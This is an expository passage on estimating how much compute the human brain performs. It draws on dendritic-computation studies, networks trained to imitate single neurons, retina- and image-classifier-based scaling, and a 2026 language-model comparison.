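*Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network* (Poirazi, Brannon and Mel, 2003) was an early attempt to turn these mechanisms into a network. The researchers simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus and activated dozens of its synapses at high frequency. They then approximated the cell with a simpler model, in which each of its several dozen thin end branches adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, and the cell body combines the results. This two-layer model explained 94 percent of the variation in the simulated cell's responses, compared with 82 percent for a single-layer model. A year later, experimenters found the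 same pattern in slices of rat cortex. Nearby inputs on one thin branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs to different branches simply added together.

The 2003 model predicts how fast the cell fires, not when each spike occurs. It also takes little compute, because simulating a few dozen subunits per neuron across the whole brain requires less than 10^17 FLOP/s.

A more striking claim is that one cell can compute functions that no single artificial unit can. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a threshold unit gives the inputs weights a and b and fires when the weighted sum reaches t. To compute exclusive-or, it must not fire when both inputs are off, so t must be above zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so a and b must each be at least t. But then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the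 unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a kind of dendritic spike that gets around this. They recorded from cells in layers 2 and 3 of human cortex, in slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. These calcium-based spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as the input grew. One active input could therefore produce a large spike and two inputs together a small one, and the researchers showed in a model of the cell that this is enough to compute exclusive-or.

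Real neurons have since solved a related problem, according to Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected*. French researchers used lasers to release glutamate, an excitatory neurotransmitter, at chosen points on a cell. Some of these inputs stood for shapes and others for colours. The cell had to respond only when a shape came with a colour, a task that no single threshold unit can do either.

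A cell could do it without dendritic spikes, though. Inputs on the same branch weaken each other, so if all the shape inputs are on one branch and all the colour inputs on another, a shape and a colour together affect the cell body more than two shapes or two colours do. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin showed in 2013 that passive dendrites are enough for some functions of this kind.

These results rule out the point neuron as a full description of a pyramidal cell. They provide much less evidence about how much compute the cell performs, because a network of three threshold units can also compute exclusive-or.

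### Dendrites in living animals

Brain-slice experiments and simulations show what dendrites can do, but not how often they do it in a working brain. In 2017, Jason Moore and colleagues published recordings from freely moving rats in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. At those rates, the cell's own firing could not have caused most of the dendritic spikes. By the rule Carlsmith uses, however, a dendritic spike counts only if it changes what the cell sends to other cells, either immediately or later through learning.

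Wong-Campos and colleagues found far less independent activity. They filmed the voltage at the cell body and in several upper dendrites of the same cell at once, in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse cortex. The voltages in the branches mostly rose and fell together. Brief spikes confined to one branch appeared about three times a minute in awake mice, and none of them set off a spike at the cell body. The researchers did see local activity when they stimulated a single branch with light, so the method could detect it.

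However, the branches' voltages were not identical. In awake mice, the correlation between branches more than 300 micrometres apart was 0.50, while identical voltages would have given about 0.85 after allowing for noise.

It isn't clear how to reconcile the two studies. Moore's rats moved about, whereas the mice rested quietly, and the mouse recordings did not include layer 5 cells, where calcium spikes are best known. For the cells and conditions that Wong-Campos and colleagues studied, a model with one or two compartments seems more accurate than one with dozens of independent units.

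A study of another brain region suggests the opposite. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes recordings that Attila Losonczy and colleagues made in CA3, part of the hippocampus, while mice explored a virtual environment for water rewards. Many cells there fire when the animal is in a particular place. When the researchers moved the reward, dendrites far from the cell body adjusted more slowly than those nearby, and some kept traces of the old location. In an entirely new environment, the far dendrites picked up the new pattern before the cell body did.

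Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* that a neuron "is already a neural network". Gabrielle Girardeau, another outside neuroscientist, was more cautious. CA3 cells connect heavily to one another, so some of what looks like independent computation in a dendrite may reflect what the surrounding cells are doing. The recordings also don't show how many operations a program would need to reproduce these differences. They seem to bear more on how a cell learns than on what makes it fire from one millisecond to the next.

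### A network trained to imitate one cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London wanted to measure the combined effect of these mechanisms. They trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict a neuron's output from its inputs, and judged the neuron's complexity by the size of the network that succeeded. Such a network is called a surrogate. They first tried a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly.

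Their main target was a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. The simulation divides the dendrites into 639 compartments, each with its own voltage, one excitatory synapse and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. The researchers fed it random spikes at constantly changing rates. At its highest, the input matched that from 8,000 excitatory synapses at one spike per second each and 2,000 inhibitory synapses at four spikes per second each. The simulated cell fired once per second on average.

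For every millisecond, the surrogate had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike. Ordinary fully connected networks fit poorly, but a temporally convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each fit well. This kind of network slides learned filters along the recent history of its inputs.

The seven-layer network predicted spikes with an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.9911. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network also explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts.

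An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because the cell is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At an AUC of 0.9911, the network scores about nine silent milliseconds in each second higher than a typical millisecond with a spike. With one hidden layer of 128 units, the AUC was 0.9769, and the number of such silent milliseconds rises to about 23. Some of these errors may be harmless, since a prediction that is one millisecond late counts as a miss.

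In the journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the team reported that a good fit required five to eight layers, and that the network also predicted the cell's responses to inputs very unlike its training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough. Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons, but London warned that this does not make a biological neuron 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one.

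Removing the NMDA receptors from the simulation gave the most informative result. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units then did as well as the seven-layer network did on the full cell, with an AUC of 0.9913 and 95.0 percent of the voltage explained. The simulated cell still had its branches, calcium channels and backward-travelling spikes, so those features alone did not require a deep network. They did add some complexity, because a single hidden unit was not enough.

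Without NMDA receptors, the surrogate also gave almost no weight to inputs at the tuft, even though the cell still produced occasional calcium spikes. Distant inputs seem to need the receptors to affect the cell's firing at all. The comparison is complicated because the researchers had to supply more input spikes after removing the receptors to keep the cell firing at the same rate.

The team also tested a single branch of a different simulated cell, with nine NMDA synapses, and found that a network with only four hidden units could imitate it. One of the four units responded best when inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. Each branch is therefore simple on its own, and most of the difficulty comes from modelling hundreds of synapses across a whole dendritic tree.

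All of these experiments compare one model with another, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine. Nobody can yet record every input to a real neuron along with its output. The simulation leaves things out, so a real cell may be more complicated.

A neuron may also be simpler in practice, if the inputs it receives in a living brain rarely require its full range of behaviour. Carlsmith lists a 2018 study by Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues, who simulated a cell from layers 2 and 3 and gave it inputs patterned on those in a living brain. A plain sum of the inputs, passed through one nonlinearity for the whole dendritic tree, predicted the cell's voltage with over 90 percent accuracy. This test is less demanding than predicting spikes to the millisecond, but it still shows that a neuron's apparent complexity depends on the cell, the inputs and the standard of accuracy.

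### From one cell to the whole brain

The seven-layer network from the 2020 preprint performs about 9 million multiply-adds for every millisecond it predicts. Each one is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as 2 FLOP. There are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, which gives

9 x 10^6 x 2 x 1,000 ≈ 2 x 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 x 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain.

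That last step treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, but most neurons are very different. Only about 1.6 x 10^10 are in the cortex, and most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have just a few short dendrites. Counting only the cortex lowers the total to about 3 x 10^20 FLOP/s.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | For 10^11 neurons | For the cortex alone |
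|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 1.3 x 10^4 | 10^15 | 2 x 10^14 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, single compartment | 1.2 x 10^6 | 10^17 | 2 x 10^16 |
| Seven-layer surrogate network | 2 x 10^10 | 2 x 10^21 | 3 x 10^20 |

Even the cortical figure is probably too high, since it assumes every cell in the cortex needs as much computation as one of the largest types. It also counts many multiplications by zero. More than half of the network's multiply-adds are in its first layer, which has a separate weight for each input, each channel and each millisecond of recent history. Even at the busiest, only about 16 of the 1,278 inputs carry a spike in a given millisecond. A program that skipped the silent inputs, as the lower estimates assume, would avoid nearly all of that layer's operations and cut the total by more than half. With that change alone, the estimate would still be far above 10^17.

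Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound because their training might have missed a much smaller network that imitates the cell equally well. Other researchers have since found smaller ones. If the simulated cell is realistic enough, the 3 x 10^20 figure is an estimate of compute that would be enough to reproduce the cortex's firing decisions, and it is probably much more than necessary.

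### Human neurons and rat neurons

The simulated cell came from a rat, so the scale-up might be too low if human neurons are more complicated. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, tested this with simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. They kept the size of the surrogate network fixed, at three layers of 128 units, and measured how badly it did on each cell. Their index is

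log10(1000 x (1 - AUC)) / 2

which is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9, so a higher score means a cell that is harder to imitate. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22.

The index is logarithmic, and its scores convert to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the same network makes roughly twice as many ranking errors on a human cell as on a rat cell. The cells ranked in almost the same order when the team tried shallower and deeper networks. In rats, layer 5 cells were harder to imitate than those in layers 2 and 3, while in humans the hardest cells were in layers 2 and 3.

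The size of the dendrites explains much of the difference. Their total surface area accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the index, while the number of branches between forks accounted for only 29 percent. The team also reports that 23 measurements of shape together explain all of the variation, but almost any 23 measurements would do so with only 24 cells.

Synapses explained part of the gap between the species, which shrank but did not disappear when Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses. Human synapses in the model have NMDA receptors that pass more current and respond more steeply to voltage, and the two properties had a large effect only in combination. On one branch of a simulated human cell, about 35 simultaneous inputs set off a sharp jump in the response with human synapses, while rat synapses produced no such jump with fewer than 50. The researchers acknowledge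 that the evidence for a steeper voltage response in human NMDA receptors is mixed.

The index does not translate into FLOP/s, and the study gives little reason to raise the estimate for the brain. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the group's page of trained networks for the version published in July 2026, lists AUCs between 0.993 and 0.996 for the human cells, all from three-layer networks. These are slightly higher than the seven-layer network's AUC for the rat cell. However, the tests differed, and these 24 simulations leave out the voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrites, so they have neither calcium spikes nor the human dendritic spikes that Gidon found. The university's announcement, Steigman's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), goes well beyond this evidence, since nobody has shown that harder-to-imitate cells make an animal more intelligent.

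An earlier index leads to a much lower estimate of compute. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* measures complexity by the largest number of NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without their affecting one another. By this measure too, human cells in layers 2 and 3 are more complex than rodent cells. If the spikes don't have to be simultaneous, the number of separate subunits could approach the number of branches. But a hundred subunits per neuron would take only about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 20,000 times less than the seven-layer network implies, though both approaches give NMDA receptors a central role.

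### What a single neuron can learn to compute

Even if only a large network can imitate a cell, the cell may not do anything useful with its complexity. *What can a neuron compute*, a preprint from June 2026, examines whether it does. Its method, TwinProp, uses a deep network as a stand-in for a detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 cell. Training requires calculating how a small change to each synapse would alter the output, which is much easier in an artificial network than in the simulation. TwinProp therefore makes the calculation in the deep network, then uses the result to adjust the strength and position of the synapses on the simulated cell.

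*What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports that the simulated cell, with synapses chosen this way, classified images and sounds much more accurately than a single threshold unit or an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved exclusive-or and 10-bit parity, the task of detecting whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or collapsed the branches.

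The TwinProp result is the best evidence so far that a pyramidal cell's dendrites could do the work of a small network, but it comes from a simulation and shows only that suitable synapses exist. TwinProp finds them with an optimisation method that has access to the whole cell, while a real neuron would have to find them with whatever learning rules the brain uses.

The logic problems also need little compute. Parity is hard for a single threshold unit because changing any one input changes the answer, but eleven units can solve it. Ten of them count the active inputs, with the first firing if at least one is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The last unit adds their outputs with alternating plus and minus signs, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The calculation takes about 30 operations. A neuron that did it every millisecond would perform the equivalent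 of 3 x 10^4 FLOP/s, several hundred thousand times less than the seven-layer network uses to imitate the same type of cell.

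## The case that the brain's detail overstates what is needed

A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers mentally uses many spikes to do what a computer does in one FLOP. This is an extreme case, because the brain did not evolve to multiply long numbers, but the same mismatch may be common. If biology uses many parts for work that takes a computer few operations, even one FLOP per spike at a synapse overestimates the compute needed. Carlsmith found the reasons to expect a figure below the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s more compelling than the reasons to expect one above it.

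### Many neurons for one variable

Neurons are noisy. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of them to represent the same variable, probably because a single neuron can't represent it reliably.

Averaging removes noise slowly. If n neurons each encode the same quantity with an independent error e, the error of their average is e/√n. If each neuron is typically off by 30 percent, getting the error down to 1 percent takes 900 neurons, whereas a computer can store the quantity that precisely in a single 7-bit number. A program that simulated all 900 neurons would use most of its operations to reproduce noise and then average it away.

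Recordings from groups of neurons also suggest redundancy. Researchers treat the activity of N neurons at one moment as a point in a space with N dimensions, one for each cell's firing rate. If the cells varied independently, the point could move anywhere in that space. In many recordings it stays close to a much smaller subspace, called a neural manifold, so a few numbers describe most of the group's activity. Carlsmith, citing a 2017 paper by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, gives a figure of about ten dimensions for local networks of thousands of neurons.

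The journal version, *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (2019), includes a simulation that shows how much compute could be saved. Wärnberg and Kumar used a network of 5,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, with about 3 million connections, to represent four variables. These variables made up two oscillators, running at 2 and 4 cycles per second. A program written by someone who knew the network's purpose could run the two oscillators directly, with a few dozen operations per time step.

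If the whole brain worked this way, reproducing its computation would take about 4 x 10^11 FLOP/s, 1/25 of the low end of Carlsmith's range. This estimate assumes that the brain's 10^11 neurons form groups of 5,000, each with ten variables, and that a program updates every variable 100 times a second from a weighted sum of all ten, which takes 200 FLOP per group per update. The estimate leaves out signals between groups and any computation more complicated than a weighted sum, so it only illustrates how much the requirement might fall.

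The figure of ten dimensions is also shaky. Wärnberg and Kumar take it from an experiment in which monkeys learned to control a brain-computer interface, and the electrodes recorded only a small subset of the neurons in the area. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found that the number of dimensions in the sensory cortex of rats grew as they included more neurons. It grew faster between trials than while the rats were responding to a stimulus.

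Brain activity recorded in an experiment may have few dimensions because the experiment is simple. In the models of *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, low-dimensional activity arose systematically only when the network's inputs were also low-dimensional. A monkey doing one laboratory task may need only a few variables, while a person writing software may need many more from the same number of cells. Carlsmith thought redundancy could make the compute requirement much smaller but didn't estimate by how much, and said it would be the first thing to investigate with more time.

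### Counting a chip's transistors

Carlsmith also imagines applying the mechanistic method to a computer that nobody understands. The V100, the $10,000 graphics chip that delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, has about 2 x 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who assigned one FLOP to each transistor at each tick would get

2 x 10^10 x 10^9 = 2 x 10^19 FLOP/s,

which is 200,000 times more than the chip can perform. The estimate is so high because a chip needs many transistors, switching many times, to carry out one multiplication.

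Programmers ran into this problem when they simulated the 6502, an old microprocessor, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about 1 million clock cycles per second. The simulation ran at about 1,000, on a computer running at about a billion, so the computer used about a million cycles to simulate each cycle of the chip. A program that reproduced the chip's instructions instead of its transistors could be far more efficient.

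Synapses may be more like transistors than like the V100's arithmetic units. But the analogy doesn't show how far to lower the brain estimate, because calculating the factor of 200,000 required knowing what the V100 does, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain.

An estimate can also be too low if it starts from too coarse a level. Suppose the chip has a block that performs a hundred multiplications per tick, and an observer mistakes it for a single multiplier. The estimate for that block will be a hundred times too small, and a copy built to that estimate won't do the chip's job. Neurons contain smaller working parts, such as ion channels and proteins, so a neuron could be more like the block than the transistor. Models that average over groups of neurons can also give estimates that are too low, because differences between cells may carry information that the task needs.

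### What evolution had to work around

Some of the brain's machinery may exist to cope with limits that engineers don't face. The brain has to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and repair itself, using slow and unreliable parts. The genome holds about 10^10 bits, too few to specify 10^14 synapses one by one. Evolution can also only modify existing designs, not start again. A computer could therefore plausibly do the same work more simply, but these limits don't show how much more simply.

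A computer might also be able to leave out whole brain regions. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, or 80 percent of the brain's total. A very small number of people are born without one. Some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, but other researchers dispute this, and the condition can seriously impair movement and thinking. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the cortex to treat severe epilepsy. In one study, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients tested before and after surgery.

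Leaving out brain regions would lower the compute estimate less than these cases suggest. The cerebellum accounts for only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and less than 10 percent of its energy use, and its most numerous cells have few synapses each. Some tasks, such as neurosurgery, probably depend on the cerebellum. Even if a task needed only half the brain, the estimate would fall by a factor of two, which is much smaller than the other uncertainties.

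### From the retina to the brain

Functional estimates don't require choosing a level of biological detail, because they scale up from the compute used by a machine that already does part of what the brain does.

The best-known example uses the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye. About a million output cells, called ganglion cells, each send the brain a signal about one patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, treats each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second, so matching it takes

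10^6 cells x 100 calculations x 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, published on Edge, Moravec adds that dozens of neurons take part in each detection. That would make a retinal neuron equivalent to only a few tens of calculations per second, while Carlsmith's range implies at least a hundred for the average neuron in the brain.

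Moravec's calculation leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different light levels, responding when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. His assumed rate of ten images a second may also be too low, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second.

Neuroscientists have since trained networks to predict when individual ganglion cells will spike, and these networks need far more compute. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the cells' variability. In 2017 Batty and colleagues used a different kind of network to capture about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the responses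 of primate cells.

The 2019 network uses about 2 x 10^10 FLOP to simulate one second. Most of that goes into its first layer, which all the simulated cells share, so the compute per cell falls as the number of cells rises. Each cell takes 2 x 10^9 FLOP/s with ten cells, a typical number for an experiment, and about 10^7 FLOP/s with 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower figure, without much confidence, and got 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. The 2017 network uses about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed that each cell needs its own copy of this network, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

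Scaling an estimate from the retina to the whole brain adds another large uncertainty, because the brain is thousands of times larger by some measures and up to a million times by others.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the 2019 network's 10^13 | From the 2017 network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
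| Energy use | 4 x 10^3 | 4 x 10^12 | 4 x 10^16 | 4 x 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 x 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 x 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 x 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 x 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Even the retina's weight is in doubt. Moravec used 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar 0.4 grams. Moravec preferred to scale from the retina to the brain by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues have different structures and preferred to scale by neuron count.

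None of these measures corrects for differences in what the tissue does. The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and its signals flow mostly in one direction. If learning needs a lot of compute, an estimate scaled up from the retina will be much too low. Moravec argued that the estimate could instead be too high, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue.

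Before any scaling, the network-based estimates for the retina are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's. Moravec estimated the compute needed to do part of the retina's job, while the networks predict its spikes, including any details that make no difference to what an animal sees. The networks may also be larger than spike prediction requires, because this research was at an early stage and nobody had established the smallest network that would work.

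A comparison with ordinary computer vision supports the lower figure. The 2019 network spends 2 x 10^10 FLOP/s on a 50 by 50 pixel black-and-white image. An efficient image classifier running ten times a second uses about half as much on a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and it identifies the main object as well as detecting edges. Forecasters want to know how much compute the task takes, so Moravec's approach suits them better, even though his figure is incomplete.

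### From image classifiers to the brain

Carlsmith made a similar estimate from the visual cortex, starting with EfficientNet-B2, a network that assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the right label about 95 percent of the time, which is roughly what a person can do. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

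Two more numbers are needed. One is p, the share of the brain's capacity that goes into classifying images. The other is k, the factor by which the network would have to grow to match people fully. The whole-brain estimate is then

10^10 x k / p.

| Assumption | Share of the brain, p | Growth factor, k | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
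| Middle: 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High: 1% of the first visual area | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 x 10^16 to 3 x 10^17 |

Some evidence suggests that image classifiers and the visual cortex do related work. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained to classify images accounted for 51.6 percent of the explainable variation in the spiking of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex. A network trained directly on the neural recordings did slightly worse, at 49.8 percent.

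Still, Carlsmith calls the values of p and k "very made-up". The growth factor of 1,000 includes a factor of ten that he "basically just pulled" out of thin air. Classifiers of the time also did much worse on unfamiliar photographs, with scores falling by 40 to 45 percentage points on one test set built to be harder. Finding every object in a picture took about 300 times as much compute as labelling the picture, so basing the estimate on that task could raise it a great deal.

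The share p may have no true value, because the visual cortex also handles movement, prediction and the animal's sense of where it is, often with the same neurons. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a lower bound such as a millionth may be meaningless. Carlsmith takes the calculation as only weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't far too low.

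Similar estimates based on hearing and language are lower. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler estimated 10^12 FLOP/s for the brain from a speech recogniser and 10^13 from a translation system. He assumed that these systems did the work of 0.1 percent and 1 percent of the brain, respectively. Kurzweil estimated 10^14 from a program that located sounds. Carlsmith did not check these figures.

### A language model in 2026

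AI systems now do much more of what people do, which makes them better machines to compare with the brain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is convenient for this comparison because anyone can download its weights, the parameters it learned in training. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives K3 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only 104 billion are active at a time. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model uses 16 of its 896 specialised subnetworks, called experts.

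Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The model therefore uses about

2 x 1.04 x 10^11 ≈ 2 x 10^11 FLOP per token.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the model's speed as 77 tokens per second. That comes to 1.6 x 10^13 FLOP/s. The real figure is somewhat higher, especially for long texts, because the model also compares each token with earlier ones.

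This estimate is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 60 times less than 10^15 FLOP/s. A single V100 could do the arithmetic fast enough, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold the parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each.

With this much runtime compute, the model can do much skilled work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic tasks that programmers do by typing commands, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7 percent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one internal trial, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking using a body model with 402 muscle components. The simulated person at first collapsed within seconds, but K3.1 Pro diagnosed its own failures and revised the controller until the person could walk for 11.2 seconds.

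It still fails at many tasks, including about a third of those in Terminal-Bench. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the earlier model had to produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from large collections of files. It took nearly an hour per task and met 51 percent of the grading criteria, second at the time to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 56 percent. By December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a broad index of ability, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

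These tests all involve work at a computer. A brain also controls a body and keeps learning as it goes, so the tests don't show that 1.6 x 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does. But they are strong evidence that skilled programming needs far less than 10^21 FLOP/s, since the model does much of that work with about a hundred million times less.

Dividing the figure by the share of the brain whose work the model does would give a whole-brain estimate. A share of 10 percent would give 1.6 x 10^14 FLOP/s, and 1 percent would give 1.6 x 10^15. But choosing the share raises the wheelbarrow problem again.

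Tokens per second are also a poor match for the speed of human thought. Moonshot AI sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast, which raises the FLOP/s to between 3 and 5 x 10^13 without making the model more capable. At the pace of human speech, about four tokens a second, the model would need less than 10^12 FLOP/s. Output speed also leaves out reading, which takes about as much compute per token as writing.

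A token also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of thinking. Many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some write much more than others. K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, so there is no human token count to compare with these.

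Comparing the total compute for a finished piece of work avoids some of these problems. If a person takes eight hours to write a report, their brain would use about 3 x 10^19 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s. A model like K3.1 Pro that read and wrote 10 million tokens for the same report would use 2 x 10^18 FLOP, about 14 times less, regardless of its speed. The comparison is fair only if the two reports are equally good.

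## Does the size of a network that imitates a neuron measure what the neuron computes?

The estimate of 2 x 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain is based on the size of one network, which Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a simulated neuron. A forecaster who concludes that human-level AI will need that much compute also assumes that a much smaller network could not imitate the cell as well, that the brain depends on details as fine as those the network reproduces, and that a cell that takes a lot of compute to predict also does a lot of useful computing.

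A sufficiency estimate needs only the smallest network found so far, since any good enough imitation can do the cell's job. Even that network is larger than necessary if the brain tolerates rougher imitations, or if much of the cell's behaviour isn't useful to the brain.

### A much smaller network

Beniaguev and colleagues tried only two families of networks. They thought other designs would probably be more compact, and they released their simulated data so that other researchers could look for them. Their own results already showed how much the estimate depends on the model used to imitate the neuron. The seven-layer network produces nearly the same outputs as the detailed simulation it copies, but runs several orders of magnitude faster. Using the simulation to measure the neuron's computation would therefore give a much higher estimate.

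Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the seven-layer network was so large because its design was poorly suited to modelling the cell. A real neuron's state, including its voltage and ion concentrations, depends on what it was a moment ago, but a convolutional network has no lasting memory, so it has to compute the cell's state from the recent history of all 1,278 inputs.

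The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron carries its state forward too, in a handful of memory units that fade at different rates. The most compact version does four things every millisecond:

1. It multiplies each arriving spike by the weight of its synapse and adds the result to a running total for that stretch of dendrite. The totals fade over about 5 milliseconds.
2. It feeds the branch totals and the current memory values into a small network with one hidden layer, which proposes a change Δm for each memory unit.
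3. It updates each unit to κm + λ(1 - κ)Δm, where m is the old value and λ is a constant that allows faster changes. The fraction kept, κ, is e^(-1/τ) for a unit with a timescale of τ milliseconds, so a unit with a timescale of 25 keeps 96 percent of its value.
4. It predicts the cell's voltage and the chance of a spike from a weighted sum of the memory units.

With 45 branches and 20 memory units, this model has 8,104 adjustable parameters. It exceeds the accuracy that Beniaguev's group treated as good enough, an AUC of 0.991. A version with 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters reached 0.9915. It also predicted the voltage slightly better than the seven-layer network, with a typical error of 0.66 millivolts compared with 0.71.

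The model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition, so the 8,104-parameter version takes

8,104 x 2 x 1,000 ≈ 1.6 x 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron.

The same rule gives rough compute estimates for the other networks that Spieler and colleagues compared, including an LSTM, an older and widely used type of network with memory.

| Network that reaches an AUC of 0.991 | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | For 10^11 neurons | For the cortex alone |
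|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10^7 | 2 x 10^10 | 2 x 10^21 | 3 x 10^20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 x 10^8 | 5 x 10^19 | 9 x 10^18 |
| ELM neuron without branches | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 | 2 x 10^18 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 2 x 10^7 | 2 x 10^18 | 3 x 10^17 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 10^7 | 10^18 | 2 x 10^17 |

The whole-brain figure therefore falls by about three orders of magnitude, with no change in the cell, the data or the standard of accuracy. It can fall a little further if the program skips silent synapses, because 4,500 of the parameters in the 8,104-parameter model are synaptic weights, which are needed only when a spike arrives. Most of the remaining work is in the small inner network, which takes about 7 x 10^6 FLOP/s. That comes to 7 x 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons and 10^17 FLOP/s for the cortex alone, which is the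 top of Carlsmith's range.

A point neuron still imitates the cell much less accurately than the ELM neuron does. When Spieler and colleagues fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire model to the same data, its AUC was 0.9117, which means that about 88 silent milliseconds in every second scored higher than a typical millisecond with a spike, compared with 8 or 9 for the ELM neuron. The ELM neuron's accuracy also fell a good deal when they removed its hidden layer or allowed it fewer than about ten memory units. The simulated cell does something that a simple sum misses. Imitating it with the ELM neuron takes about 500 times as much compute as Izhikevich's spiking model, but about 2,500 times less than the seven-layer network.

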